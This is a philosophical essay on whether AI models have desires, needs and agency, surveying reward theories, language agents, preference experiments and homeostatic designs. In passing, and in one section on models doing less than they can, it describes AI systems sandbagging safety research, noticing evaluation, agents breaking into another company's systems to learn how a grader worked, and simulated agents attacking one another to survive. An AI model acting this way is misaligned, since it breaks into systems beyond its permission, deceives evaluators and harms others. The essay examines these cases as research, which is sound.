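Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes a system that learns much as the robot mouse did in the maze, by comparing the reward it gets with the reward it expected. A reward better than expected produces a positive signal, which strengthens the behaviour that led to it. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, a beginner dancer named Juan steps back at the right moment, and his partner smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive signal, he wanted the smile or what it stood for, such as his partner's approval.

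Schroeder's theory allows for a creature that can neither move nor feel but still wants sunny days, because its representations of sunshine drive its learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this is hard to accept, since people ordinarily connect desires with actions and feelings. Schroeder can answer that science sometimes discovers surprising things about what familiar words refer to. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that, on this theory, a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants it only as a means of keeping blood sugar and the like at the right level. The reviewer also doubts Schroeder's reading of the neuroscience, because about 14% of the dopamine neurons in question respond to unpleasant stimuli such as pain, at least when the animal may be able to control them.

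Pober would keep the reward system but identify desire with the reward it *expects*. In one example, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. On the original theory, she seems to have wanted them all along, because her brain was already set to find them rewarding. On Pober's version, she starts to want them once her reward system learns to expect something good. The two versions also differ on addiction, in which the system keeps predicting more reward than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a prediction error that leaves the addict's desires unchanged, while Pober treats it as a change in those desires.

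Neither version requires a system to feel anything, but a model trained only on prediction has no desires on either, because it learned from correct answers rather than rewards. Reinforcement learning involves a reward, but the program that assigns it is often separate from the model. If so, the desire might belong to the whole training set-up, and it would end when the developers stopped updating the weights. On Pober's version, a finished model could still have desires, because it could contain an estimate of how rewarding an outcome would be.

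Arpaly and Schroeder agree with Quinn that the man has no desire to turn on radios, so they too have to allow that something can pursue a result without desiring it. So none of the three theories supports the whole argument against models trained by reinforcement learning. The argument works better against a model trained only on prediction, which may neither desire nor pursue anything.

### Desires in a text file

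Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best case for desires in existing AI is the language agent, their term for a language model run in a loop with written memories and plans. Their main example comes from Park and colleagues, who built a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. Each resident has a backstory that includes its goals, and the program records in writing what the resident observes. The language model rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the memories and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise during the day. One resident had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there and worked their answers into the plan.

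Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of desire, this agent wanted a party. It tended to do what would bring a party about, and the goal explains a day of conversations that otherwise have little in common. Some philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, require an inner representation that has a meaning and causes behaviour. The agent met this requirement too, because its memory contained an English sentence about the party, and that sentence affected its plans. The main exceptions are theories that require feeling, like Smithies's, and theories that require the functional organisation of a human mind.

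The program gave the model the sentence about the party at each planning step, and the sentence shaped the plans, so it is more than an entry that a programmer has labelled a goal. But if it is a desire, it belongs to the model and its stored text together. As in the reply to Soares, the model alone would have planned a chess tournament just as readily if given a sentence about one.

The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes merely tending to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it. Someone with a compulsion may pursue something without being attracted to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might require only that the tendency came from reasoning toward one's basic goals, and not from something like a drug. The Smallville resident could meet this condition without feeling anything. But the condition leaves out the difference that motivated Heathwood's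 distinction, between things that appeal to a person and things that don't.

### Frankish's chat game

A chatbot without a written goal is a harder case. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) takes a deliberately generous approach based on Dennett's intentional stance. Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that on the wedding day the bride was in Berdychiv and Balzac was not in Rome, and that a fan who wanted to see the place should visit Berdychiv. The easiest way to predict all these answers is to suppose that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

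But a belief about Balzac doesn't explain why the model answers at all. People usually answer a question because they want to inform or help someone. Frankish sees no reason to ascribe such desires to a language model, because informing people would not meet any need of its own. The dilemma is that treating the model as a speaker helps predict what it will say, but it seems to lack the desires that usually make people speak.

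Frankish's solution is to attribute a single desire to the model, the desire to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must give replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A chess computer similarly seems to want to play chess, but not to enjoy itself or impress anyone. Frankish concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

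This view was reasonable for a chatbot that could only chat. Frankish admits that people would also look like players of the chat game if we considered only their words, and says that the rest of their behaviour justifies attributing more desires to them. Looped models now do much more than talk. We could not have predicted from a desire to give cooperative replies that hundreds of agents would break into another company's systems to find out how a grading program worked. By Frankish's own method, then, some models now have more than one desire. He could still object that they have no needs, and that successfully predicting their behaviour would not change this.

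### An argument from new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the opposite view, that a language model has no beliefs or desires and only passes on what people have written. A photocopy of a Shakespeare biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a new sentence written by a model can inherit its meaning in this way, if the model takes the words from human text and reliably combines them into something people can understand.

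New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and list some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", a member of the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution who was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training data if nobody had called him that. A model can also draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which did not exist until then. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it, so if the model has no intentions, a person must have supplied that intention.

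Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- *The people who gave feedback during training.* Models without this training could probably do the same task.
- *The model's creators.* They might have built an identical model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its names would seem to refer just as well.
- *The person who wrote the prompt.* A random process could produce the same prompt by chance.
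- *The reader.* If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, English speakers could learn something from it, but the frog would not be speaking English.

They conclude that new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, though they accept that one could deny the names refer to anything.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the random prompt. When a hospital's computer assigns a number to a newborn, the number refers to the baby because the hospital set up the system for that purpose, and the computer needs no intention. Lederman and Mahowald remove everyone with a purpose from their example, but that makes it less obvious that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Even if it does, an intention to name something in a reply is very different from the wants people usually have in mind when they ask whether a machine wants anything.

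### The problem of unstable goals

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are confident that language models represent the world. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A model can represent the board without wanting to win, however, so this result doesn't show that the model has desires.

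Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models also have the stable tendencies to act that desires require. Coding agents that plan, test and revise their work seem to. But users set these agents' goals, many of the agents keep no memory between sessions, and their apparent values come from several layers of training and instructions that can conflict. The most serious problem is that a small change in the prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to identify a single goal behind it.

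One possibility is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own desires. A model playing chess would want to win, while the same model writing a poem in another window would have no interest in chess. Another possibility is that the model has one stable goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user. Changes between conversations are hardly evidence against the first view, because it fits almost any of them. The second is easier to refute because it predicts that the model will keep pursuing the same goal even when it has to give something up to do so.

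### What models choose when the choice has a price

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether three of Anthropic's Claude models choose what they say they like. They first invited each model to talk about a topic of its choice, using three prompts 100 times each, and recorded the most common topics. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often chose consciousness.

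Each model then explored a virtual hallway with four rooms. Every room held 20 letters of one kind: the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism that belittled it. After a tour of the rooms, the model could move around, read letters or wait. In some sessions it could explore freely. In others, once it had read four letters, it was told that entering the favourite room would now cost 20 coins and the critical one 2, out of a starting sum of 200. In a third set of sessions, the model earned coins for entering rooms, with 2 for the favourite room and 20 for the critical one. Each model had ten sessions of each kind, for a total of 90 across all models. The table gives the average share of letters read that came from the favourite room, which would be 25% if a model chose evenly among the rooms.

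| Model | Free choice | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Of the three models, Opus 4 looks most like something with a preference. It favoured the topics it had named, and still favoured them, though less, when other rooms were cheaper or paid more. Sonnet 4 had a stronger preference when choice was free, but it nearly disappeared in either of those conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hardly any preference even when choice was free. When rooms paid coins, it repeatedly entered and left the critical room, collecting 1,150 coins on average.

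The coins bought nothing, and nobody told the models what they were for. A person who gave up a favourite book for worthless tokens would either have a strange desire for tokens or believe that the experimenter wanted her to collect them. The models also misunderstood the rules. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of money when it had plenty, and Sonnet 4 didn't understand that it could stay in a room and keep reading after paying once. The first four letters came before any prices applied, so the figures include both free and paid choices.

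In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave these models and an open-source one a 42-item questionnaire about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. The answers were generally inconsistent when the prompt changed in ways that should not matter, such as an instruction to put a flower after every word. So the choices in the rooms are better evidence of preferences than the questionnaire answers, but they support a fairly stable preference in only one of the three models.

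### When a model does less than it can

A model might also show what it wants by doing less than it can. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 coding tasks when researchers describe the work as research to make models more capable, but only 40 of 100 matched tasks when they describe it as safety research, and it never mentions any reluctance.

A weak pupil and an unwilling one can hand in equally bad essays. A teacher can tell them apart by setting an equally hard essay on another topic, because a lack of skill should show in both. Similarly, if the imagined model couldn't do the coding, its score should be low whichever purpose was stated. Its score falls by a third when only the stated purpose changes, so something other than a lack of skill must be lowering it. On the action theory of desire, an aversion to the work would explain this. The case for an aversion would be stronger if the model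 abandoned a good solution in one task and invented an obstacle in another, since both leave the work undone.

Other causes could produce the same gap. Matched tasks may still differ in difficulty, and a safety description may contain details that distract the model. Training might have taught the model to hesitate at phrases such as "evading monitors", which would make its failure more like the woman's stutter than like a want. If the model suspects that someone is testing its character, it might put its effort into appearing cautious. The news site Transformer reported that, in its written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did.

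To narrow this down, an experimenter could tell the model halfway through a task that its code would now serve a different project, without changing the code it had to write. Its work should improve if it was avoiding the original purpose, but stay the same if the difficulty lay in the code. The experimenter could also let the model decline openly and without penalty. A model that wanted to avoid the work should usually decline, while one that stumbled over certain phrases would have no reason to.

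### Having a desire and playing someone who has it

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should think of a chatbot as playing a role. This suggests another explanation for a model that does worse on safety research. Its training text contains many stories about machines that resent their makers, and it might be playing one of those machines. The Claude models might likewise have talked as they did because they were playing a thoughtful AI that is fascinated by consciousness.

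An actor playing Macbeth says he wants the crown without actually wanting it, but he does want to perform well. A language model playing Frankish's chat game would have a similar desire to play its part well. A more sceptical version of the objection is that the model is only a process that produces whatever the character would say next, with no actor behind the character.

To tell whether a model has a desire or is playing a character who has one, an experimenter can find a situation in which *showing* the desire and *satisfying* it require different behaviour. The model's word is not enough, since a well-played character will insist that its desires are real. Its actions may not be enough either, because an actor can also pick up a cup and drink. But if the cup is empty, the actor can go on with the scene, while a thirsty man will look for water. Suppose a model plays a collector who longs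 for a rare stamp. It can either write the owner a moving letter, which the experimenter has made sure will fail, or fill in a dull form that will get the stamp. If it knows this and still writes the letter, it is probably playing a part. If it fills in the form, and finds another way when the form is rejected, it is pursuing the stamp.

Tagliabue and Dung recorded behaviour similar to the empty cup example. In some sessions, Sonnet 4 kept returning to its favourite room and paying to enter, but then didn't read the letters. That looks more like a display of interest than an attempt to satisfy it, although the model's confusion about the rules could also explain it. If a model hid its reluctance to do some kind of work, that would suggest the reluctance was not a performance, because a performance is usually meant for an audience.

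Researchers could also test a model by changing its character. They could tell it in different sessions that it is a bored clerk, a devoted monk or a greedy trader, and give it the same choices each time, where getting one thing means giving up another. Anything it pursued in every role would be a good candidate for its own desire. If it pursued nothing in every role, the desires would belong to the roles. Training might instead have given the model one character that no prompt could remove. If that character reliably got what it pursued, then according to the action theory, playing the character would be the same as having its desires, though Smithies would still ask whether any of it felt good to the model.

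## Whether an agent must have needs

Frankish saw no reason to think a chatbot wants to inform anyone, because informing people would not meet any need of its own. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists think all genuine goals depend on needs, such as an animal's need for food and water. In their view, a system that doesn't have to act to keep existing has no goals of its own, because nothing that happens is good or bad for it.

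A stopped watch has failed only if its owner wants it to tell the time, so nothing is wrong with it if she wears it as jewellery. A mouse that stops eating, however, will die whatever anyone wants from it. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that a living thing, unlike an inert substance, continues to exist only because of what it does, and that this is how purpose arises in nature.

### Three conditions for agency

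Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, made this idea more precise. They reviewed definitions of "agent" from AI, robotics and biology, and found that these definitions share the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They drew three conditions from this and argued that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all of them:

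- *Individuality.* The system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody groups them together. If every agent depended on an observer in this way, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end.
- *Normativity.* What the system does must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, but an animal can fail to find food.
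- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system must be the source of what it does, which means that it sometimes changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment. It need not supply all the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements of its wings.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the molecules it is made of, including the membrane that separates it from the water. The same metabolism makes sugar good for it and poison bad for it. The bacterium also changes where it goes by changing how often it tumbles. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes how bacteria swim away from sugar when it is concentrated enough to upset their water balance or acidity. This behaviour fits the second condition well, because whether sugar is good for them depends on what their bodies can tolerate.

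An unconscious hospital patient in a nurse's care meets only the first two conditions. Her body still repairs itself and maintains its boundary. The drip in her arm satisfies a norm that her body sets, since she would die without water. But the nurse controls the drip, so the patient is not acting. Barandiaran and colleagues say the same of a kitten whose mother warms it. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease fails a different condition, because the person produces the movement but it serves none of their norms.

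These verdicts apply to one interaction at a time. If the patient wakes up and reaches for a glass of water, she is an agent in drinking it, even though the nurse still controls the drip.

Barandiaran and colleagues also describe the kind of organisation that could meet the conditions. It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and any process would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. (Abel and colleagues would add that someone still has to choose what to count as a process.) A living cell is the clearest example, but the definition doesn't mention life, and Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that an agent need not be alive.

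### How language models fare

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents.

They say that a model fails the individuality condition because engineers build and maintain it and answering questions doesn't change it. It is also unclear whether the system would be the text passing through the model, the fixed set of mathematical operations, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is computing.

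In their view, a model fails the normativity condition because it is trained to reduce an error that engineers have defined and is not at risk if it gets things wrong. They add that a model finds its mistakes only when someone prompts it to look for them. That claim is out of date, since coding models now routinely run a test, find an error and correct it. But their main point still holds, because a model can detect a failed test without being worse off for the failure.

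Barandiaran and Almendros are more generous about the third condition, interactional asymmetry, and accept that extensions such as running a model in a loop partly meet it. A bare model only reacts to its prompt, but a looped model can write a plan, carry out the first step and revise the rest, so it partly creates the situation it responds to next.

They compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs to pursue his goal. The comparison is awkward for them because he is plainly an agent. They could answer that he has a body to keep alive, and so meets the first two conditions with or without his notes. If so, a looped model's dependence on written notes isn't what stops it from being an agent, and the dispute is about needs.

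An agent's needs don't have to be bodily. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a person is also a network of habits, which survive through practice and support one another. A woman who thinks of herself as a philosopher stays up late to finish a paper, and writing it strengthens the habits that make her a philosopher. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy.

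The theory needs this extension because people often act against their bodily needs. A hunger striker is an agent, but she is not trying to stay fed. The extension also makes it easier for a machine to qualify as an agent, however. Suppose a looped model keeps notes on how it likes to work, follows them and adds to them. These notes are a little like habits, except that they don't fade without use. An engineer could change that by deleting any note the model hadn't used for a week, so that its way of working would last only as long as the model kept it up. It is hard to say whether this would give the system a need or only make its notes harder to keep.

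### Whether an agent must have a body

Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, argues that agency requires embodiment for a different reason: an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the world it inhabits. A looped model that reads and edits files does this in a small way. Miller accepts that a system can be an agent in a limited world, such as a simple game, and counts some AI models as low-level agents. Miller thinks a high level of agency requires a much richer connection to the world.

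Part of the evidence comes from the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball. A program that had learned the game struggled when researchers moved the paddle up the screen, while people adapted quickly. Miller suggests that people find this easier because they always act through the same hands and eyes. That may be right, but it concerns how well a skill transfers to new situations, which is closer to intelligence than to agency. If the program was ever pursuing points, it was already doing so before the researchers moved the paddle.

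For Barandiaran and colleagues, a body matters mainly because the agent has to maintain it. The two arguments can lead to different conclusions. A language model connected to a robot arm could manipulate objects and still have nothing to lose. A paralysed woman who communicates by moving her eyes can manipulate very little, but she has a great deal to lose, and few people would doubt that she is an agent.

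### Reward as the reduction of a need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns a reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) instead calculate the reward from the state of the body. Their theory combines reinforcement learning with homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within narrow limits.

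Each of these conditions has a set point, its ideal value. The animal's drive is its distance from all the set points together:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of condition i, and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers m and n control how strongly large deviations count. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

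r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of energy and 3 units short of water. Its drive is √(16 + 9) = 5. If it eats 4 units of food, only the water deficit remains, so its drive falls to 3 and it gets a reward of 2. If it eats the same amount when all its needs are met, its energy rises 4 units above the set point, so its drive rises from 0 to 4 and the reward is −4. The value of food here depends on the animal's state, whereas the robot mouse's cheese was worth 10 points however much the mouse had eaten.

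Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that earns as much reward as possible also stays as close as possible to its set points, provided that it discounts the future. In the example, if the animal eats first and then drinks 3 units of water, it earns 2 and then 3. If it drinks first, the drive falls only to 4, so it earns 1 and then 4. Without discounting, both orders total 5, because the total depends only on the first and last states. An animal could nearly starve on the way and still earn the same total. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating first is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, and drinking first is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Discounting therefore favors eating first, which brings the drive down faster.

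The theory also explains why animals act before they lack anything. In one experiment, researchers injected animals with alcohol every day after the same signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to do the same, because warming up early reduced how far their temperature later deviated from normal.

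This partly explains why a squirrel hides nuts long before it is hungry, which simple feedback could not explain. But if the squirrel discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per day, a meal 100 days away would be worth almost nothing to it now, so Tomasello's suggestion that squirrels inherit the goal of hiding nuts is still useful.

However, the formulas work equally well whether h is the sugar in a mouse's blood or a number in a spreadsheet. A system built with them behaves as if it had needs, but whether it really has any depends on what the numbers measure.

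### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, point out that researchers who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals rarely say whose goals they mean. They propose machines with their own goal of self-preservation. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a machine would need information about its internal state to detect threats to itself, and that soft robotics could provide the materials. Man and Damasio suggest that the machines might also develop something equivalent to feelings.

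Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried out part of this idea in a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They object that designers of earlier "homeostatic" systems merely attached that label to arbitrary values, and that the systems' own operation was never at risk. Here, the digits affect the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each example. At every hundredth picture, the program can accept or reject the digit. Accepting a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the learning rate, and accepting one from 5 to 9 raises it. Before deciding, the program checks on recent pictures whether the new rate would make it more accurate.

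Man and colleagues then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that a picture of a zero might count as a nine. Without swaps, a network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating network. With about one swap for every 100 pictures, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. Man and colleagues tested the method on only two simple sets of images and did not compare it with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate.

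The network has something at stake, because a bad learning rate makes it worse at its task, but it has less at stake than Man and colleagues suggest. They compare it to someone who must tell coffee from beer because she drinks both to regulate her alertness. If she mistakes beer for coffee, the beer still makes her drowsy. The published algorithm, however, changes the learning rate according to the label the network *guessed*. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7, taking the digit raises the learning rate as a real 7 would.

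A machine's needs can also conflict with the work people want it to do. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that AI systems track internal conditions such as energy, heat and mechanical strain, and be penalized for leaving the safe range. It aims to prevent success at a task from making up for a serious internal breakdown. A weighted penalty would not guarantee this by itself. If each unit of overheating subtracts 2 points, a task worth 11 points still justifies 5 units of overheating, so the designer also needs a very high weight or a fixed limit. *Artificial Id* (2026) addresses the opposite risk, that a machine's drives might override its instructions. It would let an internal drive affect which activities a system continues or drops, but only within hard constraints.

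### Whether a number called hunger is a need

Giving a language model needs is much easier in a simulation. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) gives each simulated person five needs (fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy) and stores them as numbers between 0 and 1. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) makes hunger and tiredness build up until the agent acts to reduce them. For example, hunger might rise by 1 an hour from 6 to 8, and a meal might then bring it down to 3.

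*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) objects that the desires in a similar system, D2A, come from text in a prompt and not from lasting deficits. But a number can last without representing a need. If hunger rises to its maximum and the program runs as well as before, the system has lost nothing. The number could still work like a desire on the action theory, because it can steer the agent toward food.

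A program described in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) illustrates the difference between a regulated variable and a need. It runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and regulates four internal variables, including one called "energy" that is separate from its balance on the blockchain. If the program had to pay for its own computing from that balance, it could run out of money and stop while its "energy" was exactly at the set point. In that case, the balance would be a much better candidate for a need than "energy".

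Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents based on language models in a grid world with patches of food. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1, and an agent whose energy reached zero died and disappeared from the simulation. They described the world and the possible actions to the agents, but did not tell them to survive.

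In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the route was safe, but only 33% of the time when the route led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time on both routes. All these percentages are multiples of a sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials.

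Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up survival habits from their training text. That is plausible, but having such habits isn't the same as having needs. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate of attack fell from 83% to 17%. Reminding a person that she is playing a board game can also make her stop caring about her pieces, but it can't take away real hunger.

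Very little is also lost when an agent reaches zero. The language model is unaffected and goes on running the other agents. If the agent is the looped model with its own notes, it does come to an end, but those notes covered only the last three steps. In *OpenLife*, Masumori (2026) similarly classifies current AI agents as sophisticated automation because they pursue tasks that people have defined, whereas an autonomous agent would get its norms from the conditions of its own persistence.

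### A robot that must recharge

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low has a stronger case for having needs, because it stops when the battery is empty. But its motors, wheels and stored map remain intact, and it will start again when someone charges it. A bacterium that goes without energy for long enough breaks down, and nobody can restart it.

A tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out, stop nearly all of its metabolism for years and revive in water, so the ability to restart can't be the whole difference between the robot and a living thing. The more important difference is that an active tardigrade continually rebuilds its own body, while the robot's activity does nothing to maintain its motors or wheels.

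An engineer could make the robot a little more like an organism by storing its map in memory that goes blank without power. The battery would then preserve the map, the map would let the robot find its dock, and the dock would recharge the battery. If any of these processes failed, the others would soon fail too. This is close to the network of processes that Barandiaran and colleagues describe, although it is very small and excludes most of the robot.

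Barandiaran and colleagues could object that a programmer chose the rule that sends the robot home, for example when the battery reaches 15%. In a note to their definition, they say that a part of a system acts as an external constraint if it regulates by a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. But evolution has fixed many of an organism's rules as well. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether a reflex counts as agency if it helps an organism but works independently of the rest of it. If they count the reflex, they have little reason to exclude the robot. If they exclude both, much animal behaviour no longer counts as agency.

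### When every need is met

Suppose a woman with food, warmth, medical care and company guaranteed for life does a crossword. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, her drive is zero, so no action can earn her a positive reward at that moment. Under the formula, she has no reason to do the crossword rather than sit still.

Defenders of needs have a good answer to the simplest version of this objection. A need doesn't disappear when it is met. The woman doing the crossword would still die without food, so she is still the kind of system that can be an agent. But these defenders judge agency one interaction at a time, and on their definition doing the crossword is an action only if it helps to maintain something in her. They would probably say it maintains her habits, or her sense of herself as someone who likes puzzles.

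That works less well for the first crossword she ever tries, especially if she hates it and never does another. She has no such habit to maintain, but she is clearly acting. One could say she has a more general habit of trying new things, or a need for novelty, which is one of the blockchain program's four variables. But if defenders can always find a need behind an action after the fact, the requirement no longer rules anything out. Whether curiosity is a need like hunger depends partly on what animals and machines do when they have no task.

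Masumori and Ikegami's simulation included a version of this case. When food was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini settled near the food, as a system that acts only on its needs should. Agents based on GPT-4o kept moving around, although moving used twice as much energy as staying still. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a drive to explore that doesn't depend on immediate survival. But the agents may have moved simply because the prompt listed four directions they could move in.

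### Whether the view defines life instead

Barandiaran and colleagues' definition separates agency from life, even though everything that clearly meets its three conditions is alive. A cell that lets water pass through its membrane by osmosis, for example, is alive but isn't acting. Moreno, a theorist of biological autonomy, draws a similar line between the processes that build and maintain an organism and those that manage its dealings with the environment, and counts only the latter as agency. Rosslenbroich and colleagues contrast their view with Moreno's, since they think life and agency always go together.

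It is harder to show that self-maintenance belongs in the definition of agency. A candle flame melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning, but nobody thinks it has failed when it goes out. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that a flame doesn't adjust its behaviour to stay alight. That is fair, but it suggests that the adjustment matters more than the self-maintenance. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a problematic ambiguity in how enactive theorists define value and norms.

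Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, also argues that agency requires more than self-maintenance. A whirlpool keeps its own form as long as energy flows through it, but an agent must also have an internal goal. Farnsworth thinks only organisms so far meet both requirements. He also thinks someone could in principle write the whole behaviour of *Stentor*, a single-celled organism, as an algorithm and run it on electronic circuits.

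Suppose engineers put those circuits into a tiny robot. It moves toward food, avoids chemicals that would harm a *Stentor* and changes tactics exactly as a *Stentor* does, but it runs on mains electricity and doesn't need food. On the needs view, only the living *Stentor* is acting. A defender of this view could say that the robot has no reason to avoid the chemicals, because they can't harm it. That seems right, but it shows only that the robot has no welfare to protect. The robot could still have a goal, just as a courier can be determined to deliver a parcel even if nothing good or bad will happen to her as a result.

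The view is attractive mainly because it explains how a system can succeed or fail without anyone to judge it. Butlin's account offers another explanation, since the robot mouse got its goal from learning and was never in danger of dying. Needs may well explain why animals evolved the ability to pursue goals, but an ability can extend beyond its original purpose. People in Mesopotamia probably developed writing to keep accounts, for example, but people also use it for poetry.

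## Whether an agent must explore without a task

People and other animals often explore and play when their needs are met and nobody has asked them to. A woman tries her first crossword, a toddler empties a cupboard, and a kitten attacks a piece of string. One view of agency starts from this behaviour. It holds that an agent is active before it has a goal and finds some of its goals by acting, whereas a tool does nothing until somebody gives it a goal.

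On this view, many AI systems look much less like agents. OpenAI's mathematics model took its problems from mathematicians, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. The strong version of this view is that an agent sometimes acts with no goal at all. The weaker version is only that an agent can acquire a particular goal by stumbling on something it was not looking for.

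### Infants and monkeys without a task

In 1969 the psychologists Carolyn and David Rovee ran a ribbon from the ankles of infants about ten weeks old to a mobile hanging over the cot. Infants that age kick now and then anyway, but with the ribbon attached, every kick shook the mobile, and harder kicks shook it more. Within minutes the infants were kicking two or three times as often. In a comparison group, the mobile moved whether or not the infants kicked, and their kicking did not rise in the same way, so excitement at seeing the mobile move did not by itself explain the increase.

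The infants cannot have started with the goal of moving the mobile by kicking, because they had no way of knowing that they could. As the weaker version describes, they kicked, the mobile moved, and then they kicked to make it move.

Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer found something similar in rhesus monkeys in 1950. They left a mechanical puzzle, held shut by a pin, a hook and a hasp, in the cages of four monkeys for 12 days. The monkeys took it apart even though it was empty, and became good at it, while four others, whose puzzles were already open, did much worse in later tests. When the experimenters then put food in the puzzle, the monkeys performed worse. Harlow concluded that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things. A monkey can survive without satisfying this drive, so it isn't a need like hunger.

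It is harder to say whether infants are ever active without *any* goal. The neuroscientist Rhodri Cusack and colleagues have proposed that human infants are helpless for so long because they are going through something like a language model's first stage of training. On this view, infants take in patterns passively, and what they learn does not yet affect what they do. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu reply in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents* that infants act on their surroundings from the start. Within weeks they cry to attract a caregiver, and between two and five months they begin making sounds specifically to get adults to respond. Cusack's proposal seems to predict that infants who start moving early, and so have a shorter passive period, will learn less well afterwards. But infants who walk earlier tend to develop language skills earlier.

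This reply supports the idea that agents are active from the beginning, but it counts against the strong version, because Zettersten and colleagues think the activity serves goals from birth. They point out that infants rarely set out to learn words, but pick up "bye-bye" and "uh-oh" because they want to communicate. A newborn may therefore have a few broad motives, such as contact with a caregiver, and discover more specific goals while pursuing them.

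Even the weaker version of the exploration requirement can't apply to every action. A retired man who has followed the same routine for ten years explores almost nothing, but he is clearly acting when he makes his tea. At most, an agent must be *able* to find goals by exploring, or must have found some of its goals that way.

### Two meanings of "undirected"

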